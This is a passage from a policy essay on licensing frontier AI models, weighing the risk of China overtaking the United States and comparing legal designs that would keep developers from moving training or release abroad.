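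If American developers only held back releases, Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to distil. ChinaTalk suggests that if distillation saves Chinese developers about six months, holding releases back for an extra six months might change the balance between the two countries very little.

Other writers think Chinese developers depend on American models much less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that a frontier model's answers are a very useful starting point for teaching a new model to reason, but says distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, most distillation is fairly harmless processing of existing data, and the effect of the campaigns Anthropic reported is very mixed.

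It is also uncertain whether a distilled model must remain weaker than the original. A White House memo in April 2026 said that models made through unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

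American developers are now trying to stop distillation, and succeeding would change the effect of a licence. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards, such as hiding a model's full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards. If the safeguards keep working, Chinese developers should fall further behind, which would give the United States more time for safety reviews. But Chinese developers would also depend less on American releases, so delaying those releases would do less to slow them down.

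### Chips and money

Chinese developers can use an American delay only if they have the means to train better models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian identifies advanced chips and memory as the main constraint. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but extra power can't make up for a shortage of chips. The November rule on renting chips abroad may tighten this constraint if the US government can enforce the rule.

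Researchers are also unlikely to move to China in large numbers during a delay. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Chinese developers pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and a chip shortage leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas.

Chinese developers also have less money than American ones. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most of them give their best models away. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a House committee on China that Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, were short of computing power and capital.

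American developers could lose a large share of their computing power and still keep most of the lead it gives them, because each further improvement takes several times as much computing power. If a 16-fold advantage puts them 13 months ahead, each doubling accounts for a little over three months. A rule that halved the computing power they could use would therefore set them back about three months.

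Other estimates put the loss from halving the advantage higher. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so halving the advantage would shorten the lead by roughly four to seven months. The essay still concludes that safety rules are too small a burden to decide the race. That is reasonable for paperwork and testing, but a licence that took a year to obtain would be a much larger burden.

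### China's own rules

Chinese developers need a security assessment and registration before a public release. This is closer to a licence than anything in force in the United States, though most leading models now pass quickly. People who say that licensing would help China sometimes wrongly assume that Chinese developers face no rules.

But the Chinese rules don't restrict training, so they slow the release of models more than their development. They also have a different purpose. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, the Chinese government updated its AI safety framework in September to reduce the risk that people would use AI against its political system, ideology or critical infrastructure, not to hold back developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai.

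China may also restrict who can use its models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* adds that the talks covered both downloadable models and models that companies keep on their own servers. Officials also considered limits on who could invest in AI start-ups. Neither report describes a final decision.

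China already has some controls on foreign money. It has ordered Moonshot to get government approval before accepting foreign venture capital, according to an opinion column in Business Standard, and in April it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. In May it introduced broader rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

Restrictions on exporting Chinese models would weaken the argument that licensing helps China, because foreign customers couldn't switch to those models. But Chinese developers could still improve them at home. Limits on foreign investment might slow the developers more, unless China's government or investors replaced the money.

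Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment expects that China will have to accept that some models will become dangerous, according to The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. If it does, Chinese developers might also face longer delays, but nobody can count on that when deciding how long an American licence should take.

### Whether customers would switch

During a licensing delay, customers can keep using the American models already on sale. They would have reason to switch only if a Chinese model were better, or nearly as good and much cheaper. Suppose American developers finish a better model every four months and Chinese models are seven months behind. Without a delay, the best American model on sale is four months old just before the next release. If every release came three months late, it would be seven months old by then, and Chinese models would briefly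 match it. If every release came one month late, it would be at most five months old, and Chinese models would still be behind.

Price can matter more to customers than a few months of progress. Some American companies have already chosen Chinese models to save money, The News reports. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 attracted particular interest because it came close to the leading American models at a much lower price. These companies switched when the US had no licensing requirement, so if others switch after one is introduced, licensing won't necessarily be the cause.

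The effect on China would also depend on where the customers are. If the United States required a licence to release any frontier model there, Chinese developers would have to apply too. The rule would be hard to enforce against downloaded models, but large companies might avoid unlicensed ones for legal reasons. Chinese developers could gain customers in other countries if the rule also stopped American companies from selling there while they waited for approval.

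Chinese developers might also struggle to serve everyone who wanted to switch. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers soon after it launched Kimi K3. Customers can run downloadable models on other companies' chips, but much of the revenue then goes to the chips' owners. ChinaTalk also concludes that revenue lost by American developers would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

Customers who switched to Chinese models might not come back quickly. A company that has built its software around one model has to retest that software before changing to another, so even a short period in which Chinese models were better could have lasting effects. The size of this risk is unknown because no licence has yet held back all the leading American developers at once.

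### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

American developers have voluntarily slowed down in 2026, which gives some idea of the effect of a short delay. The Indian Express reported that after its security incidents, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI announced that it had restarted the run on 28 August, and within a week it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

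Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November ...", Amodei wrote in a 30 November essay quoted by Tech Trenches. The reason he gave was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

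The company is still running smaller experiments, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones.

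Six weeks is short compared with a seven-month lead, but a delay of that length matters more than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that speed, a six-week delay would set Anthropic back as much as a three-month delay would have a year ago. The same speed would help Anthropic widen its lead again afterwards, unless Chinese developers were accelerating too.

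Anthropic is using some of the delay to protect itself against theft. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company has moved its most sensitive work to highly restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Stolen weights would let a rival catch up at once, so a delay that prevented a theft could leave the United States further ahead, and so could a licence that required better security.

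An earlier delay was longer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. The delay did not put China ahead, since no Chinese model has taken first place on Epoch AI's index. But other American developers kept releasing models during those months, whereas a national licence would delay all of them at the same time.

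Outsiders can't easily check these delays. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. But it thinks the delay is real, because Anthropic had already told investors in an October prospectus that it had postponed a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because funds that follow a global share index had to buy the stock that day.

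The pauses show that American developers can stop for weeks without losing their lead to China, but not what would happen if every developer had to stop for several months or wait before each new model.

### Trump, Amodei and the supporters of an agreement

Trump rejects any slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, and he has called AI executives' warnings a hoax. Sacks said that companies worried about their own models didn't need anyone's permission to slow down, according to The Straits Times. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its American rivals first, which gives it a reason to want a law that binds them all.

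Amodei wants such a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he argues that American developers need to slow down enough to make their models safe. Mathur reports that Amodei's proposal would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of models whose risks they considered unacceptable.

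Amodei accepted in September that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wants to widen the lead with tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and with measures against theft and distillation. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks it has more room to do so than Amodei allows.

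Qian doubts that a larger lead would settle the argument. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, any rule that slows developers will look too dangerous. Opponents of licensing who cite competition with China would make a stronger case if they said how much delay they would accept.

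Others want both countries to slow down together. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for a joint slowdown, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, goes further, calling for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. An agreement would remove the danger of China overtaking the US while American developers waited, but only if each country could check that the other was complying.

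China's government has rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development". That suspicion is easier to understand because Amodei also supports export controls, which would give American developers more time by holding Chinese developers back. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the agreement doesn't oblige either of them to slow down.

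## How can licensing be designed so that moving does not help?

An American licence can't slow developers in China, but lawmakers can write it so that an American developer gains little by leaving. They have five main ways to do this: conditions on access to the market, duties on the company and its affiliates, duties on cloud and chip suppliers, recognition of foreign approvals, and international agreement.

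Suppose the United States requires a licence for frontier models. A developer in San Francisco trains a model in a rented Norwegian data centre, uses it only for its own research for six months, and then publishes the weights for anyone to download. The table shows which stages each design would cover if Norway had no licence of its own.

| Design | Training in Norway | Internal research | Published weights |
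|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access condition | No | Usually not | At publication, but hardly at all once others have copies |
| Duties on the company and its affiliates | Yes | Yes, if the regulator finds out about it | Only what the developer itself does |
| Duties on cloud and chip suppliers | Yes, if the data centre depends on American chips | Only if it uses many chips | No |
| Recognition of foreign approvals | Not until Norway adopts an equivalent licence | Not until Norway's licence covers it | Not until Norway licenses publication |
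| International agreement | Yes, if Norway joins or needs chips from members | Partly | Only in member countries |

### Conditions on access to the market

A market-access condition depends on where a developer offers its model, so the developer would gain nothing by training abroad, opening a subsidiary or moving its headquarters. The condition also burdens customers, who have to wait for the model while the regulator decides.

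In the example, nothing triggers this rule for the first six months because the developer hasn't offered the model to anyone, although it may already be using the model to write code and design its successor. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this stage can be riskier than a public release because companies often remove safeguards from the versions they use internally, and may let those versions change code or launch training runs.

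Kwon and Casper found that all four legal frameworks they compared have gaps in how they cover internal use. One of these frameworks, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is a 2025 federal bill that would require developers to give the government code, training data and weights on request. But the bill enforces this by banning deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company, so it provides no way to punish a developer that uses its model only internally.

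The EU AI Act may cover more, because it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into such a system. Kwon and Casper don't think the Act's exemption for scientific research covers work on commercial models. But the developer in the example does its research in San Francisco, so it may not have put anything into service in the EU.

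*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about badly chosen legal terms, describes an older example of such a gap. A 1967 treaty banned countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, so the Soviet Union planned missiles that would strike before completing a full orbit. A licensing rule triggered by sale would leave a similar gap if a model is dangerous before it is sold.

The licence would apply when the developer published the weights, because the developer would then be offering the model to Americans along with everyone else. The government could fine the developer for publishing without permission, but the regulator could do little after that. Gomes thinks one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain weights that people can copy. He also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.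 People may therefore soon be using a version that the regulator never tested.

### Duties on the company and its affiliates

A licence based on control would cover the Norwegian run from its first day, because engineers in San Francisco direct it. It would also cover the internal research and the decision to publish. The developer could not avoid the licence by using subsidiaries or rented chips, but a new foreign company outside its control would not need one. The rule would burden American developers more than foreign ones selling to the same customers, unless Congress combined it with a market-access condition.

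Regulators would find it harder to learn about internal use than to write a law that covers it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state a confidential summary every three months. Kwon and Casper note that developers don't have to include the underlying test data, and that neither state has an independent way to check the summaries. Some duties begin only when a developer uses a model "extensively", a term neither law defines. New York makes large developers register, so the state will know who they are, but the register won't show which models they use internally.

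Models also change after a regulator has assessed them. A developer might train an approved model on the company's own code and connect it to new tools. The two state laws let the developer decide which changes are large enough to disclose. A licence would need its own definition of such changes, or the developer could gradually turn the approved model into one that the regulator had never assessed.

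Kwon and Casper describe two possible triggers for rules on internal use. The rules could apply once a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This trigger fits the danger well, but the regulator would depend on what the company reported. Alternatively, the rules could apply once the computing power used to run the model passes a threshold, which is easier to check but may be a poor guide to risk.

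They also mention withholding permission to release a model until the company has shown that it followed the rules internally. The developer in the example would then have a reason to keep good records from the start, because it plans to publish its model. A company that planned to keep its model to itself would not have that reason.

### Duties on cloud and chip suppliers

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests licensing large data centres as well as developers and models. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not provide computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers that trained frontier models. A regulator could compare these reports to notice a developer that had split one training run among several data centres.

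One proposal is a threshold of 10^24 operations for models, a hundredth of California's 10^26. Running at 40 percent of full speed, 1,000 H100 chips would take about a month to reach 10^24 operations but nearly eight years to reach 10^26. A law covering only today's frontier models could therefore exempt far more data centres.

The United States could use its control of chips to make Norwegian data centres check licences, much as its November rule makes them check for Chinese customers. This would stop developers from avoiding licensing by renting or building abroad, unless they already had enough chips or could buy them from a supplier outside American control. Data centres would pay for the checks, and their customers would lose some privacy.

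Suppliers can do much less about a finished model, because running one takes far fewer chips than training it. For example, the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, which would fit in the memory of 18 H100s. Someone who downloaded a model of that size could run it in a data centre far too small to need a licence. The developer's internal research might use thousands of chips, but the supplier couldn't easily tell that research from other work.

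### Recognition of foreign approvals

Recognising equivalent foreign licences makes moving less attractive without forbidding it. If Norway introduced such a licence, the American regulator could accept Norwegian approval. The developer could still train in Norway, but it would have to meet the same standard.

Recognition also saves money and time. Suppose three countries each require $100 million of testing and a three-month review. A developer that applied to them one after another would pay $300 million and wait nine months. With full recognition, it would pay $100 million and wait three months. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes a similar case for certifying AI systems against shared standards.

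Governments first have to agree on what counts as equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that countries differ in what their reporting duties specify, whether they regulate AI through a general law or existing rules for each industry, whether a bad test result has consequences, and whether they ban harmful conduct or dangerous capabilities. A test that can't lead to a refusal is not equivalent to a licence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their national accreditation bodies have joined an international recognition arrangement. Membership can make a foreign tester easier to trust, but the countries' laws may still differ.

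If one country approved models too easily, developers would apply there and use its approval everywhere else. Publishing a model's weights would make this worse, because other countries couldn't undo the release. Governments could recognise each other's approvals for training and ordinary sales but require a joint decision before anyone published the weights of a frontier model.

### Certifying countries and restricting chips

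Countries may be tempted to attract developers with weaker rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that international bodies may be needed to monitor countries. Two proposals would also give countries a commercial reason to comply.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt international standards and show that it could enforce them. The standards could include licences for models, developers and data centres. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips and models to those countries.

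Governments are often reluctant to enforce treaties because they lose money and goodwill when they punish another country. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that didn't apply them would lose its own certificate. They concede that such an agreement would be harder to start and could fall apart if a large market left.

In the example, Norway would have to license the training run to get a certificate. If it didn't, the United States would ban products made with the model. The ban could include products that the model had only helped develop, so it would cover some internal research that an ordinary rule about sales misses. But a customs officer can't tell from a drug which model helped design it. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and the published weights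 would cross borders without passing through customs.

Trager and colleagues' best evidence comes from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This suggests that outside pressure can change national laws, although they note that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

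In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes restricting chip exports instead of restricting imports. An international agency would set standards for frontier AI and check compliance, eventually by inspecting data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. Domestic rules could require approval before each frontier training run.

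This would be the strongest barrier to training in Norway, because Norway would need a proper licensing system to keep receiving chips. Belfield compares a country that tried to attract developers with weak rules to a tax haven, and asks why chip-producing countries would supply it. He thinks few countries would need to act, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the most important steps in making advanced chips. A country also couldn't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations would soon make them uncompetitive.

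Belfield expects three objections:

- Companies would smuggle chips or develop their own. He replies that existing export controls already give them reason to, and that most assessments find little smuggling.
- The agreement would divide the world unfairly, and importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He accepts that this is a real cost.
- China would see it as hostile. He answers that current controls simply deny China the best chips, while his agreement would offer a way to regain access.

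His reply on smuggling looks weaker now that Chinese developers are known to have rented large numbers of chips abroad. American policy has also moved away from his proposal, since the July rule on chips for the UAE sets no safety conditions. The United States also has no licensing law of its own, so it would not meet the condition that his proposal would have it impose on other countries.

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* treats developers' ability to exploit differences between national rules as one of four reasons for countries to cooperate. It finds strong benefits from international oversight of companies that provide computing power and from shared evaluation of models, but lower or mixed benefits from internationalising chip distribution. This favours supervising data centres over limiting who may buy chips.

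A smaller group of countries could start. Trager and colleagues think allies would find it easier to share information and agree quickly, though countries outside the group might see its standards as less legitimate. Lancieri expects pressure to form clubs of countries with similar interests, but thinks the high stakes will make agreement difficult. A club that included the main chip producers could stop most frontier training from moving outside it, but without them it would have to use access to its members' markets as leverage.

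### How much leverage a market gives

The value of a market determines how much its government can demand before developers withdraw. The EU's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of the American one, and Britain's is roughly an eighth. Suppose a developer's profits are in the same proportions, and it earns $10 billion a year in the United States. Suppose also that each government requires $100 million of paperwork and testing, plus a three-month wait that costs the developer 15 percent of that year's profit in its market.

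| | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | $10bn | $6.7bn | $1.25bn |
| Cost of the licence, as a share of profit | 16% | 16% | 23% |
| The same, if the market also requires a separate model costing $1bn a year | 26% | 31% | 103% |

The developer would stay in all three markets if each required only tests and a short wait. If Britain also demanded a separate model, the developer would lose money by staying there. In reality, it might leave before staying became unprofitable, for example if it had few engineers to spare or feared that other countries would copy the British rules.

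The United States also has the headquarters of most leading developers and controls much of the chip supply, so it can use all the designs. The EU depends mainly on its market. It has some influence over chips through the Dutch company ASML, but would need the Dutch government's help to use it. Britain has neither a very large market nor control over chips. Ritchie and colleagues recommend that Britain base its rules on what many companies already do and align them with the EU's rules and existing international commitments. They think it could then set a high standard without driving innovation abroad.

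### Objections to extending the rules abroad

Other governments may retaliate. The US administration has already accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign its code, and Ritchie and colleagues say the administration may treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach. A regulating country can reduce the risk by applying the same rules to its own developers and acting with other countries. That may not satisfy a government that rejects any foreign control over its companies. Britain is also more vulnerable to a trade dispute with the US than the EU is.

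Trade law is a smaller obstacle. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as the restrictions don't discriminate unjustifiably. A tribunal would probably consider how important the aim was, how much the measure contributed to it, how much it restricted trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

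The last question could be a problem for a ban on all AI from uncertified countries. A careful developer in such a country could argue that the importing country should have tested its model instead of banning it. Governments could let developers apply for individual approval, but that would weaken the pressure on their home countries to adopt licensing.

Regulators may also lack the staff and knowledge to enforce the rules. Belfield replies that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. For countries that can't afford a specialist regulator, Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organization could monitor developers on request. They would let the leading AI countries inspect their own companies, to keep trade secrets from foreign officials.

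An international body would need more evidence than a national regulator, because it would have to satisfy governments that distrust each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly distinguishes the needs of national regulators from those of treaty inspectors. Tools good enough for domestic licensing may therefore not be enough to verify a treaty.

Users may also lose access to useful models. Ritchie and colleagues warn that very strict and broad British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without greatly reducing global risks. Gomes argues that restrictions can push people towards foreign providers with less oversight, and that countries without advanced chips depend heavily on models they can download.

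A high licensing threshold partly answers this objection, because people could keep using older and smaller models while a new frontier model waited for approval. But if the regulator refused a model altogether, users would permanently lose its benefits, and the regulator would have to justify the refusal by the harm it prevented.

### Why a quick decision may matter more than reach

Governments can also discourage moving by making the licence less costly to obtain. In the earlier example, moving cost $2 billion, paperwork and testing cost $100 million a year, and each month of delay cost $500 million. Suppose the developer plans five years ahead and isn't sure whether the law would still apply after it moved. Moving pays if:

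chance that the law no longer applies × 5 × yearly cost of the rules > $2 billion

The table shows how likely the law must be to apply abroad before moving stops paying.

| Wait each year | Yearly cost of the rules | Cost over five years | Chance of the law applying abroad needed to deter the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $1.6bn | $8bn | 75% |
| One month | $0.6bn | $3bn | 33% |
| Two weeks | $0.35bn | $1.75bn | None |

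With a two-week wait, the developer would stay even if the law had no effect abroad. With a three-month wait, it would stay only if the government had at least a 75 percent chance of applying its law there. That chance might depend on courts, foreign data centres and the president, all of which regulators can control less easily than their own speed.

The result depends on what the wait delays. If it delays sales everywhere, at the earlier figure of $1.5 billion a month, the law would need a 53 percent chance of applying abroad to make moving unprofitable, even with a two-week wait. Renting chips abroad also avoids most of the $2 billion. A developer that paid $750 million a year in rent to avoid the two-week wait would still gain if it earned more than $400 million from the chips this freed at home.

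Predictable decision dates also give developers less reason to move. A developer that knows when the decision will come can reserve chips to start afterwards. At $3 an hour for each chip, reserving 100,000 chips costs about $216 million a month. If the decision comes three months late, the developer has to pay about $650 million for chips it can't use for that run, though it may find other work for them.

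A government could make licensing decisions faster by setting a deadline, hiring enough specialists and starting the review early. Belfield points out that companies already assess risks while they plan a training run, so a regulator could examine those assessments before the chips are ready. The FDA's 30-day limit for reviewing drug trials is a possible model, but an understaffed AI regulator with the same limit might let a dangerous run begin because it had not finished its review.

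A developer that expects to be refused a license would still have a strong reason to leave, even if the regulator decides quickly. The law therefore needs to apply abroad most reliably to the models that a regulator is most likely to refuse.
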